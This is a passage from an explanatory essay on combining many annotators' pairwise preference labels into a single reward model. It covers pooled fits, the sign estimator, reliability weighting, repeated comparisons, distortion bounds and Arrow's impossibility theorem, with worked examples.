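They prove that this recovers the ranking by average utility if people's tastes are symmetric around the average. For any pair of responses, users whose utility gap exceeds the average gap by some amount must be as common as users whose gap falls short by the same amount. The deviations then cancel, so a response gets more than half the labels exactly when its average utility is higher. Normal distributions of taste, which econometricians often assume, satisfy this condition.

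Ordinary pooling can fail even when tastes are symmetric. In one of the paper's examples, with feature names added here for illustration, half of the users give detail a weight of 2 and friendliness a weight of −1, and the other half give detail a weight of 0 and friendliness a weight of 1. The average weights are therefore 1 for detail and 0 for friendliness. But the first group chooses more decisively, so pooling multiplies its weights by 0.14 and the other group's by 0.21. As a result, the pooled reward gives friendliness 23% as much weight as detail. The sign estimator gives friendliness no weight, because the more detailed response gets most of the labels in every pair, however friendly the other response is.

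To test the sign estimator, Aouad and colleagues had a language model imitate 200 people, using summaries of interviews of about 500 questions each. The imitated people compared answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers estimated a utility vector for each person and checked how closely each method recovered the average. Ordinary pooling was off by 63.2 degrees and disagreed with the average utility about which response was better in 11.6% of pairs. The sign estimator was off by 41.6 degrees and disagreed in 8.2% of pairs. The imitated people's tastes didn't have to be symmetric, so the sign estimator seems to tolerate some violation of its main assumption, symmetry. It also did better than an algorithm that tracked who supplied each label and grouped users with similar tastes.

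An error of 41.6 degrees is still large, and the target itself assumes a unit for comparing people's utilities. The researchers inferred each imitated person's utilities from choice probabilities and gave everybody the same noise scale, so the "true" average is Edgeworth's sum divided by the number of people. If some people were noisy because they were tired, the sign estimator would more accurately recover an average that gave them too little weight. The sign estimator also can't help with a lopsided split on a single pair. In the example with the 70% majority, the response still gets more than half the labels, so the sign estimator picks it, as pooling does.

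### How many labels each person supplies

The number of labels per person varies widely between datasets. LM Arena is a website where users compare chatbots' answers. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) gives its January 2024 data as 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of about 2.7 votes each. MultiPref, which Kaufmann and colleagues used for their tests on language data, has 10,461 pairs of responses with four annotations each from a pool of 227 people, or about 184 annotations per person. *PEBS* uses 26,876 pairs from 1,391 participants in PRISM, or about 19 pairs per participant.

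The largest collection comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare if its brakes failed. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used more than 18 million comparisons from it.

| Dataset | People | Labels | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM Arena, January 2024 | 90,000 | 240,000 | 2.7 |
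| Moral Machine | 1,303,778 | 18,254,285 | 14 |
| PRISM | 1,391 | 26,876 | 19 |
| MultiPref | 227 | 41,844 | 184 |

These averages hide differences between people in the same dataset. In a pooled reward, someone who labels 200 pairs has as much influence as 200 equally consistent people who label one pair each. In the PRISM ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, the annotators who contributed most of the repeated ratings appeared to be more consistent than the rest. If that is generally true, prolific annotators gain influence from both the number of their labels and their consistency.

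A developer's recruitment rules also affect how much weight annotators get. Each pair in MultiPref has two labels from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers, so experts supply half of the labels whatever their share of the 227 annotators. To imitate typical data collection, Kaufmann and colleagues randomly kept one of the four labels for each pair. They sampled by annotator rather than by comparison because a small uniform sample of comparisons would leave very few per annotator, perhaps only one.

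People whom the developer doesn't recruit provide no labels, so they have no influence. Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the human annotation for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), an open reward-modelling project, and together they produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. Their work accounted for only a couple of percent of the final training data but produced most of the gain in performance, so a few people's judgments can strongly affect a model with many users.

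*Cheems* (2025), which builds Chinese reward models, used 29 professional annotators, who each made about 40 three-way comparisons a day. Two annotators judged each prompt independently and discussed any disagreements until they reached a consensus based on written guidelines rather than personal judgment. The number of labels from each annotator matters less here because the guidelines are supposed to settle disputes, but whoever writes the guidelines then influences every label.

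### When nobody records who chose

A developer can correct for unequal numbers of labels only if they know who supplied each label. PRISM and MultiPref keep annotators' identities, but as *PEBS* points out, the standard training formula drops this information and treats all the labels as one person's choices.

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulate two annotators who compare coffees served at different temperatures. One likes iced coffee and supplies 40% of the labels, while the other likes hot coffee and supplies the rest. The data don't record which annotator made each choice. A model trained on the pooled labels learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator enjoys.

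The researchers found the same pattern with text. They simulated one annotator who liked short sentences and another who liked long ones, and mixed their labels equally. The trained model produced medium-length sentences much more often than a model imitating either annotator would. When they instead simulated a single annotator who liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to produce both.

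Giving the minority a larger weight, such as raising the iced-coffee drinker's share from two-fifths to a half, would still combine two people's tastes into one score. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee drinkers, without knowing their identities, by training a model that allowed for two kinds of annotator. The same approach failed in the larger experiment with sentences, and they describe the problem as open.

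### Giving each person the same total weight

If the developer knows which annotator supplied each label, they can divide each label's penalty by the number of labels that annotator supplied. Annotator i's influence on a single pair then falls from n_i · (p_i − 1/2) to p_i − 1/2. Suppose Ann chooses A in 95% of her 100 labels for a pair, and Ben chooses A in 30% of his 300. Pooling gives A 185 of the 400 labels, or 46%, so B wins. After the division, A's share is the average of 95% and 30%, which is 62.5%, so A wins, as it did when they labelled equally often. Annotators no longer gain influence by supplying more labels, but those who choose more consistently still have more influence.

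Giving annotators equal total weight also makes the result less certain. If Ann labels the pair 400 times and Ben 4 times, each of Ben's labels counts as much as 100 of Ann's. The standard error of A's share (the typical size of its random error) rises from about 1 percentage point under pooling to 11 with equal weighting, and nearly all of that error comes from Ben's four labels. The developer has to choose between an estimate that mostly reflects Ann and a much noisier one that represents both equally.

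With many prompts, "the same weight" is ambiguous. Suppose Ann labels 100 different pairs once each, and Ben labels only one of those pairs, once. If the developer divides each label by the person's total number of labels, Ben's label counts 100 times as much as Ann's on the pair they share. If the developer divides by the number of labels each person gave to that pair, their labels count equally there, but Ann has much more influence on the reward model as a whole. The first method gives everyone the same total weight, as equal ranges did, but spreads it over the pairs the developer assigned, which may not be the ones the person cares about most.

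A pooled reward can also give equal weight to groups rather than individuals. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) uses Moral Machine data, where each respondent made only about 13 comparisons. That is too few to model individual respondents accurately, so the researchers fitted one model to each country and let the countries vote. If every country has one vote, a person in a small country has more influence than a person in a large one.

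### Averaging separate fits

In an early example of summing separate fits, Noothigattu and colleagues built a system that learns a model of each voter's preferences from that voter's comparisons. The system averages the models' parameters to form a single model, then applies a voting rule to that model when a new dilemma arises.

The averaging decides the outcome before the final vote. The system uses Thurstone's model with the same noise variance for everyone, so it averages scaled utilities. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that for such a model, any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and responds sensibly to extra support will accept the option with the highest utility. The Borda count and the Copeland rule both meet these conditions. A steady voter therefore counts for more than a noisy one, even though the system appears to give everyone a vote.

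Noothigattu and colleagues warn against reading choice probabilities as social benefits. They criticise a kidney allocation system that other researchers developed in parallel. It learned weights for eight types of patient from the choices of 289 online workers and used the sum of these weights to break ties. They write that if people prefer to save a younger patient over an older one with probability 0.9, this doesn't mean the younger patient is nine times as valuable to society. Using Thurstone's model avoids this ratio, but averaging the fitted utilities still measures each voter's utilities in units of that voter's noise.

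Separate fits also have a problem when someone answers a pair the same way every time, because the estimated log-odds are then infinite, as Aiyer and Shao note. With three labels each on a pair, Ann would give the same answer throughout 86% of the time and Ben 37%. It would then be impossible to add up the raw estimates, or one such person would decide the result. Repeated comparisons can reduce this problem, but a dataset like LM Arena has fewer than three votes per user across all prompts.

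*PEBS* uses a compromise between separate fits and pooling, though for ratings instead of comparisons. For each person it estimates a slope and a baseline that convert the reward model's score into that person's rating, and then moves both towards the average for everyone. The weight on a person's own estimate is

variation between people / (variation between people + sampling error of the person's estimate).

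When someone has given few ratings, the estimate for them has a large sampling error, so the method treats them almost as an average person. As they supply more ratings, it relies more on their own estimate. On PRISM's 100-point scale, the typical prediction error was 25.5 points with one conversion for everyone, 23.7 with separate conversions for each person, and 23.3 with the method's compromise between the two.

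When a developer adds up several people's converted scores, people with steeper slopes have more influence on the total. For a person with few ratings, that influence depends mostly on other people's data. The conversions don't change which response the model ranks first for any one person, as long as every slope is positive.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

Some developers deliberately give unreliable annotators less weight. The simplest way is to exclude them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes collecting labels from a chatbot's ordinary users by showing them answers from two models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should favour the stronger model more often, while casual users might pick each half the time. The method estimates each user's attentiveness from their choices over time and trains only on the attentive users' labels. All other users get zero weight,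 including any who read carefully but prefer the weaker model's style.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate reliability from how annotators vote on the same pairs. They object that majority labels treat a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. Their method assumes that each pair has a hidden true preference. It alternates between estimating these preferences from the votes, giving more weight to accurate annotators, and re-estimating each annotator's accuracy by comparing their votes with those estimates. An annotator's reliability score is their average accuracy across the possible true answers.

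The method uses these scores to measure how much reliable annotators agree about each pair, and gives pairs with more agreement more weight in training. The weight runs from 0.5 for an even split to nearly 1 for a unanimous vote, so a unanimous pair counts at most twice as much as an evenly split one.

The argument for this is that it corrects errors. If one response really is better, a developer should give more weight to the people who are more often right, as in the earlier example where Ann's and Ben's log-odds measured how likely each response was to be correct. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that many prompts have no single correct response. They describe the hidden preference as a statistical device for combining conflicting labels into one signal.

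But combining labels this way can erase a stable difference in taste. Suppose ten annotators each compare many pairs of answers, one short and one long. Seven always pick the short answer and three always pick the long one. If the method starts from the majority's choices, it estimates that short answers are truly preferred and that the three are always wrong. Ignoring ties, their reliability scores are zero, so the weighted vote is unanimous and these pairs get the full weight of a consensus. Because the method treats the three as always wrong, its estimate of the true preference even counts their votes for the long answer as evidence for the short one.

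A model in which the long answers are truly better and the seven are always wrong fits the votes as well as this interpretation does. The method arrives at the majority's view because it starts from that view.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) weights each comparison instead of each annotator. The method modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A label with weight 1 counts as usual, one with weight 0.5 has no effect, and one with weight 0 counts as a label for the other response. The method first trains a model on all the labels, then reduces the weight of those that strongly conflict with the model's predictions, sometimes to 0. A person with unusual tastes may produce many such labels, and the method can then train on the opposite of their choices.

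To test the method, Luo and colleagues reversed 10% to 30% of the labels in a dataset. The trained model did no worse as the share of reversed labels rose, and it did better than a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels. The reversed labels were known errors, so the test supports using the method to correct errors. The improvement over ordinary DPO on the original labels is harder to interpret, because it could come from correcting annotators' mistakes or from overriding their minority tastes.

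Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any such method can detect reversed labels. Suppose someone knows the true gap d between two responses and has one label for the pair, which is equally likely to be genuine or reversed. Even the best test misclassifies the label with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|), which is 5% for a gap of 2.94 and 30% for a gap of 0.85. When preferences are weak, reversed labels are therefore hard to identify, and the method is likely to leave errors in the data or overrule genuine choices.

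Reliability weights increase the advantage that pooling already gives steady annotators. Suppose the developer tests Ann and Ben on other questions with known answers and finds that Ann is right 95% of the time and Ben 70%. The developer then multiplies each of their labels by the log-odds of being right, 2.94 for Ann and 0.85 for Ben, and pools the results. On the disputed pair, Ann's influence per label is 0.45 × 2.94 = 1.32, and Ben's is 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17. Ann has nearly eight times as much influence as Ben, compared with 2.25 times in an ordinary pooled fit and 3.5 times in a sum of scaled utilities.

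A ratio of eight could be reasonable if A and B were answers to a factual question and each label were an independent attempt to get it right. If they are two styles of recipe, Ann's accuracy on other questions is no reason to count her enjoyment more than Ben's. A developer who applies the same reliability weights to both kinds of question is setting welfare weights on questions of taste, even if they only meant to correct errors.

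## Whether more comparisons per annotator recover average welfare

Asking each annotator the same question several times can only partly help a developer who worries that a pooled reward gives the wrong people too much weight. Pooled labels mix different people's preferences. If A gets 60% of the labels, everyone may mildly prefer it, or 60% of people may love it while 40% hate it. Repeated answers from each person can distinguish these cases. But each person's choices reveal utility only as a multiple of that person's noise scale, and repeating the question doesn't reveal that scale, so the developer still can't calculate the group's average utility.

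### Two populations with the same vote share

Suppose that in population 1, 80% of people have a scaled gain of 1 from response A and 20% have a scaled loss of 10. In population 2, everyone has a scaled gain of 0.34. The majority in population 1 pick A 73% of the time and the minority almost never do, so A wins 58.5% of single comparisons, the same as in population 2. With one label per person, a developer can't tell the populations apart, however many people provide labels. But the mean scaled utility of switching to A is −1.2 in population 1 and +0.34 in population 2.

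The populations look alike because a very strong preference moves a vote share little more than a fairly strong one, as in a pooled fit. For example, the minority's loss of 10 lowers A's share hardly more than a loss of 5 would. Halpern and colleagues note that vote shares reliably identify average welfare only if choice probability rises linearly with the utility gap. One label per person would then be enough, because the share of labels for A would rise and fall with the average gap.

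Now suppose each person answers twice, and the second answer doesn't depend on the first.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A both times | 42.8% | 34.2% |
| One of each | 31.5% | 48.6% |
| B both times | 25.8% | 17.2% |
| Mean scaled utility of A over B | −1.2 | +0.34 |

People in population 1 contradict themselves less often because many of them have a strong preference, so the second answer is enough to tell these two populations apart.

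But suppose the minority's noise scale in population 1 is a tenth of the majority's. If we measure everyone's utility in units of the majority's noise, the minority loses 1 from A instead of 10. The average is then 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = +0.6, so A is the better response. As proved earlier, multiplying utility and noise by the same number doesn't change the choice probabilities. The percentages in the table therefore don't change either, and the same would be true for any number of answers per annotator.

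### The worst case with one label per person

Gölz and colleagues set the unit problem aside and calculate how much harm mixing can do. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same temperature parameter β. They measure a method by its distortion, which is the worst-case ratio across populations of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half of the highest achievable average.

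Some distortion is unavoidable with one comparison per user. Suppose β is 4.6, so that someone choosing between responses with utilities of 1 and 0 picks the worse one 1% of the time. Response A has a utility of 1 for 30% of users, who get 0 from every other response. The remaining 70% get 0 from A and 0.19 from each of the others. Against any other response, A gets 99% of the minority's labels and 29% of the majority's, or half of all labels. The other responses also tie with each other, because nobody prefers one of them to another.

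Since every pair is tied, the labels give no clue about which response is A. Its average utility is 0.30, while the others average 0.14. If there are many responses, a rule that can only guess will nearly always miss A and get less than half of the possible average. The ratio rises to 2.34 as the minority gets smaller. Gölz and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

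when there are many responses and each user makes one comparison.

This formula is the ratio of two slopes of the logistic curve. For a very weak preference, each unit of scaled utility changes the choice probability by 0.25. The strongest possible preference, a gap of 4.6, changes it by 0.49 in total, or 0.107 per unit. Vote shares can therefore exaggerate weak preferences relative to strong ones by a factor of up to 0.25 / 0.107, or 2.34.

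Nash learning, which trains a language model towards a maximal lottery, achieves this limit. Its policy ties with or beats every other policy in a vote, including the one with the highest average utility, so the exaggeration can affect only that one comparison. Ordinary training ranks responses by how they do against a typical rival. The exaggeration can affect the scores of both the winner and the best response, so Gölz and colleagues can prove only an upper bound equal to the square of Nash learning's distortion. They also show that ordinary training's distortion is always strictly worse than Nash learning's when there are at least three responses. When β is large, ordinary training's distortion is at least about β.

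| β | Chance of picking utility 0 over utility 1 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Noisier choices improve the guarantee because they keep people on the straighter part of the curve relating utility differences to choice probabilities. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user. The first type has utilities of 6, 1 and 4 for three responses, and the second has 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average utility, at 5. Ordinary training ranks the first response highest when everyone's noise scale is 1, but ranks the second response highest when the noise scale is 2.

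At the other extreme, people make no mistakes and the labels contain no evidence of preference strength. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show that mixing can then do great harm even if everyone agrees. They treat a language model as a fixed set of strategies for answering, and training as learning which strategy to use for each question. The model can't tell all questions apart, so it has to use the same strategy for many of them, and the questions act like voters with different preferences. Zhao and colleagues prove that even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, the best possible average utility can exceed the trained model's by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

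### When the model has to stay close to its starting point

The distortion figures in the table don't account for the drift penalty, so Gölz and colleagues also compare each method with the best policy within the same distance of the starting model. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, but the distortion of ordinary training can grow exponentially with β.

Their proof uses three responses, A, B and C. Suppose, for example, that β is 10. One user in 5,000 has a utility of 1 for B and 0 for A and C. Everyone else has a utility of 1 for C, 0.1 for A and 0 for B. The average utility is 0.1 for A and 0.0002 for B. If C appears in the data more than 25,000 times as often as A or B, nearly all the comparisons involving A or B are against C. B wins 0.025% of its comparisons with C, while A wins 0.022%, because a few users strongly prefer B. Ordinary training therefore gives B the higher score,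 although A would win 73% of direct comparisons with B.

This error would do no harm if the model could learn to give C, which has the highest score and the highest average utility. But if the starting model almost never gives C, and the limit on drift keeps it that way, training can only shift probability between A and B. It moves nearly all the probability to B, which has one five-hundredth of A's average utility.

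The example needs an extreme mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those the starting model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly ordinary training can do when these responses match. They also prove that the distortion of ordinary training has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. They think this is a concern for LM Arena, which ranks chatbots with the same statistical method and deliberately shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often.

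If users make two or more comparisons each, the lower bound of 2.34 no longer applies to every rule, but it still applies to rules that give little probability to a response that loses to every other response by majority. Such rules can disfavor the response with the highest mean scaled utility. In population 1, B has a higher mean than A but loses to it by 58.5% to 41.5%. A developer who wants the highest average must therefore be willing to choose a response that loses every majority vote, and collecting several comparisons from each user is one way to find out when to do so.

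### How many times to repeat a question

Aiyer and Shao calculate how many repeated comparisons are needed to rank chatbots by average utility across users and tasks. For each randomly drawn user and task, the user compares the same two chatbots d times. Utilities again lie between 0 and 1, everyone has the same known β, and nothing else restricts how one person's utilities relate to another's. The difficulty depends on Δ (delta), the smallest difference in average utility between any two chatbots.

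The obvious method estimates each user's utility gap by maximum likelihood, clips the estimate to between −1 and 1, and averages over users. This average is biased. Suppose β is 1 and a user's true gap is 1, so she picks the better answer 73% of the time. If she picks it less often than that in the sample, the estimate falls below 1, but if she picks it more often, the estimate is clipped to 1, so the errors don't cancel. The estimates average about 0.9 with 100 repetitions and about 0.99 with 10,000.

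The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of repetitions per user and task, so reducing it below Δ can take on the order of 1/Δ² repetitions. Adding users doesn't reduce the bias, because the average still converges to the wrong number. Aiyer and Shao tested this on a simulated population with 32 repetitions per user and task. The obvious method found the correct ranking in 2.8% of simulations with 100,000 user-task combinations, and in none with a million or ten million.

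Better methods use the fact that log-odds equal an infinite sum:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = [p − (1 − p)] + [p² − (1 − p)²] / 2 + [p³ − (1 − p)³] / 3 + …

Here p³ is the chance that someone picks A three times in a row, so three answers are enough to estimate the third term without bias. With d answers, a developer can estimate the first d terms, and the error from leaving out the rest shrinks exponentially as d grows. The number of answers needed therefore grows only with log(1/Δ). Reducing Δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 roughly doubles that number, whereas the obvious method might need 10,000 times as many answers.

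One of Aiyer and Shao's methods computes this sum from the number of times each response won. If A wins W times out of d, the estimated gap is

[(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − W))] / β,

where a bracket with no terms counts as zero. Someone who picks A three times out of three gets a scaled gap of 1.83 instead of an infinite one, so one such person can no longer decide the result.

More consistent annotators need more repetitions. Ann picks A 95% of the time, and her true value is 2.94. Her first three terms add up to 1.64, the first ten to 2.43 and the first fifty to 2.92. Ben's true value is 0.85, and his first three terms add up to 0.71 and the first ten to 0.84.

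Another of their methods, called Russian roulette, saves labels by asking a random number of times. It usually stops after one or two answers but occasionally continues, and it gives the later terms extra weight to compensate for how rarely it collects them. The average number of answers per user and task then stays constant as Δ shrinks, though the developer still needs to be able to ask some people many times.

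### Why two answers are not always enough

Aiyer and Shao also prove that no method can do better than log(1/Δ) in the worst case. This is because d answers per person reveal only the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d, and two populations can share all of these averages but differ in their average log-odds.

In a third population, half the members pick A 87.7% of the time and the other half pick it 29.2% of the time. If everyone answers twice, 42.8% pick A both times, 31.5% pick one of each and 25.8% pick B both times, exactly as in population 1. But the mean scaled utility is +0.54 in this population and −1.2 in population 1. A third answer distinguishes them, because 35.0% of this population pick A three times in a row, compared with 31.3% of population 1. For any number of answers per person, Aiyer and Shao construct pairs of populations that give the same distribution of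 answers but differ in average utility. The largest possible difference in average utility within such a pair shrinks exponentially as the number of answers grows.

The sign estimator doesn't need repeated comparisons, but it requires tastes to be symmetric around their average. Tastes in Population 1 are not symmetric, so the sign estimator would pick A there, as ordinary pooling does.

### What the tests on Arena data found

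To see how much this matters with realistic preferences, Aiyer and Shao grouped prompts from 140,000 LM Arena votes into 30 clusters and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each. They used the scores to build utilities for five chatbots, setting the chatbots' average utilities only 0.005 apart. With the clusters in their real proportions, the obvious method, the sum method and Russian roulette could recover the ranking from one comparison per user and task, given enough users.

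They then changed the proportions to make the obvious method fail, without changing any chatbot's average utility or any cluster's weight by more than a factor of five. The obvious method now needed 96 repetitions, while the sum method and Russian roulette needed up to 4. A third improved method, which corrects the obvious method's estimates with a lookup table, needed 16 in both cases. In a fully synthetic test, reducing the gap from 0.015 to 0.002 increased the repetitions needed from 512 to 24,576 for the obvious method and from 4 to 12 for the sum method.

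Mixing can reverse a ranking, but it didn't with the real mix of prompts. The repeated answers in these tests were also simulated. Aiyer and Shao set β to 1, so no simulated user picked the better answer more than 73% of the time. People as consistent as Ann would need many more repetitions. Estimating scaled utility with a bias below 0.01 takes about 10 answers from someone who picks the same response 73% of the time, about 60 at 95% and about 320 at 99%.

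Real annotators may also remember their earlier answers. If everyone in population 2 repeated their first answer from memory, 58.5% would always pick A and 41.5% would always pick B. The developer would see a population divided between two strong preferences instead of one that mildly prefers A. Spacing the questions out would help, though annotators' moods or standards might change in the meantime.

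### Linking labels or asking a richer question

Under stronger assumptions about tastes, two comparisons per annotator can identify how types of people are distributed in the population. Halpern and colleagues describe two such results, by Chidambaram and co-authors and by Ge and co-authors. Both treat a person's utility as a weighted sum of a response's features and require some mild conditions. These results are compatible with Aiyer and Shao's lower bound because Aiyer and Shao allow a person's utility on one task to be unrelated to their utility on another, while in the linear models, comparisons of different pairs are evidence about the same few weights.

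Knowing which labels came from the same person also lets a developer tell apart the two cases in the earlier example, where every pair is tied but the compromise is B in one case and A in the other. The person who picks A over B also picks B over C when B is the compromise, but picks C over B when A is the compromise.

The link also matters for goals other than the average. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the Nash product favours the first. One comparison per person can't distinguish this evenly split population from one in which everyone is indifferent between the responses. A "no difference" button would distinguish them with a single question, if people press it when they are indifferent. Halpern and colleagues also report a result by Cherapanamjeri and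 co-authors, who ask people to pick the best of three responses instead of two. Under suitable conditions, these choices identify essentially everything about the distribution of utilities in their model.

Two labels per person still don't determine the unit of that person's utility. In the version by Ge and co-authors, annotators make no errors, so the overall size of each person's feature weights must be set by convention. Chidambaram and co-authors use Bradley-Terry choices, which identify that size only relative to the noise in that person's choices.

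### What annotator information makes learnable

Shirali and colleagues ask what a developer can learn when people fall into a few types, each with its own reward. Earlier proofs showed that anonymous labels can't identify the ranking by average reward, and Shirali and colleagues extend these proofs to any continuous choice curve. They then consider two ways of adding information about annotators when using direct methods such as DPO.

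The cheaper way is to record pairs of labels from the same person, which a developer can use to estimate how much people's utility gaps vary. If m is the average gap and V is its variance across people, A's share of the labels is approximately

logistic(m) + ½ · logistic″(m) · V,

where logistic″ is the second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends. Ordinary DPO uses only the first term. Adding the second partly corrects for mixing when people's gaps are fairly similar. It fails for population 1, where V is 19.4 and the formula gives A an impossible 116% of the labels.

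A more expensive way to recover the average reward is to have someone of every type label every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that training only on the unanimous verdicts then recovers it. Suppose Ann and Ben represent the two types, and pick A over B with probabilities 0.95 and 0.30. The probability that both pick A is 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, and the probability that both pick B is 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035. The log-odds of a unanimous A against a unanimous B are ln(0.285 / 0.035) = 2.10, which is the sum of Ann's log-odds (2.94) and Ben's (−0.85), up to rounding. Multiplying the probabilities adds the log-odds, so unanimous verdicts preserve this sum, which ordinary pooling distorts.

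But Ann and Ben disagree 68% of the time, and unanimity quickly becomes rare with more people. Ten people in the proportions of population 1 would all agree only about once in 37,000 rounds. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for direct methods of this kind with more than three types, any training penalty that reliably finds the best policy has to ignore every pair on which people disagree.

Shirali and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning Meta's language model Llama 3 8B on labels from three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Ordinary reward modelling ranked 89.6% of test pairs the same way as the average reward, and training on unanimous labels raised this to 93.9%. For DPO, the share rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The simulated annotators relabelled each pair until they agreed, which would be expensive with people. Shirali and colleagues suggest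 fitting a reward model to each type and using the average of their rewards to label new data. This uses every label, but the developer has to know which type each annotator belongs to.

### The assumption that everyone is equally noisy

All of these guarantees for average utility use the same choice curve for everyone. Gölz and colleagues use one β, as do Aiyer and Shao, and Shirali and colleagues fix the curve for all types. Aiyer and Shao also assume that the developer knows β, but using the wrong β in the sum method would change every estimated gap by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking can change if β differs between people, or between tasks for the same person.

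Unequal noise also makes the worst case with one label per person much worse. In the example with β at 4.6, suppose the 30% who love A are ten times noisier than everyone else, so they pick A only 61% of the time. Every pair is still tied if the other 70% have a utility of 0.04 for each of the other responses. A's average utility is still 0.30, but the others now average 0.03, so a rule that guesses between tied responses can lose a factor of 10 in average utility instead of 2.2. This factor grows without limit as the minority gets noisier, so Nash learning's guarantee of 2.34 requires everyone to be equally noisy.

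Limiting utilities to between 0 and 1 doesn't replace the assumption, as the earlier example with a β of 5 showed. In population 1, the average gain from A could still be between −0.2 and +0.8 under this limit. Assuming a common β of 10 would narrow this range to −0.12.

Shirali and colleagues argue for average reward as the target by proving that only a weighted sum of rewards ranks options the same way under every set of rewards consistent with the data. This rules out maximin and the Nash product, because adding a constant to one annotator type's rewards can change the rankings these rules produce without changing any choice probabilities. But the proof holds the choice curve fixed. If each type can have its own noise scale, multiplying one type's rewards and noise by the same positive number also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, but can reverse the ranking by average reward.

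If noise differs between people, a method that recovers "average utility" under these assumptions recovers the average of u_i / s_i. Up to a constant factor, this is Edgeworth's total divided by the number of people, so it is average welfare only for someone who accepts his unit. More repetitions make the estimate more precise, but they don't help justify the unit. With unlimited answers from everyone in population 1, a developer would know that the average scaled utility of A over B is exactly −1.2, but A would still be the better response if the minority's noise scale were less than 0.4 times the majority's.

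## Whether Arrow's impossibility theorem is escaped or hidden

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem that seems to rule out any acceptable way of combining people's rankings into one group ranking. A reward model learns from many people's choices and always ranks the responses, so its developer must be either breaking one of Arrow's conditions or using more information than rankings. Ordinary pooling breaks a condition. Adding up scores fitted separately for each annotator uses the noise in annotators' choices as extra information, and whether this escapes the theorem depends on what the noise measures.

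### Arrow's four conditions

Arrow studied rules that take everyone's ranking of the options and return a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists four conditions on such rules. For annotators and responses, they are:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a ranking whatever coherent rankings the annotators have.
- Unanimity: if every annotator prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
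- Non-dictatorship: there is no annotator whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever the others prefer.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each annotator ranks A against B.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three responses. The group ranking has to be transitive, so if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C. Majority voting on each pair meets the last three conditions, but for Ana, Bob and Carla it puts red above blue, blue above green and green above red, which isn't a ranking. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a similar theorem covers rules that pick only a winner, so it doesn't help much that a chatbot may need only a best response.

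### What a rule may know about utility

Arrow's rules take only people's rankings as input. In 1970 Amartya Sen restated the problem so that a rule could take everyone's utility numbers as input, and asked which features of those numbers it may use. If people's units aren't comparable, for example, multiplying Ben's utilities by 50 must not change the group ranking, because the new numbers describe him just as well as the old ones did.

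Sen showed that cardinal utility alone doesn't avoid Arrow's result. In an earlier example, Ann's utilities for A and B were 10 and 7, and Ben's were 2 and 4. If we subtract 7 from Ann's numbers and divide by 3, they become 1 and 0. If we subtract 2 from Ben's and multiply by 50, they become 0 and 100. Without a way to compare their units, a rule has to rank A and B the same way before and after these changes. Similar changes could produce any other numbers that put A higher for Ann and B higher for Ben. Independence rules out using a third response to measure the relative size of these gaps. The ranking of A and B can therefore depend only on who prefers which, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

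Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler extended the result in 1977, confirming a conjecture by the economist Paul Samuelson. They allowed the group's preferences to be cardinal as well, and proved that under a continuity condition the rule must still be a dictatorship.

Arrow's result changes if people's utilities share a unit, so that gaps in utility can be compared between people but levels cannot. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that, in this case, any rule that treats people alike and meets slightly stronger versions of Arrow's conditions must rank options by the sum of utilities. Kevin Roberts showed in 1980 that without requiring equal treatment, the possible rules are essentially weighted sums.

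| What the rule may use | Changes that must leave the ranking alone | Rules that satisfy Arrow's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's order | Any order-preserving change, separate for each person | None |
| Sizes of gaps within each person | Each person's own multiplier and own constant | None |
| Gaps in a shared unit | One multiplier for everybody, own constant for each | Weighted sums |
| Levels on a shared scale | The same order-preserving change for everybody | Maximin, among others |

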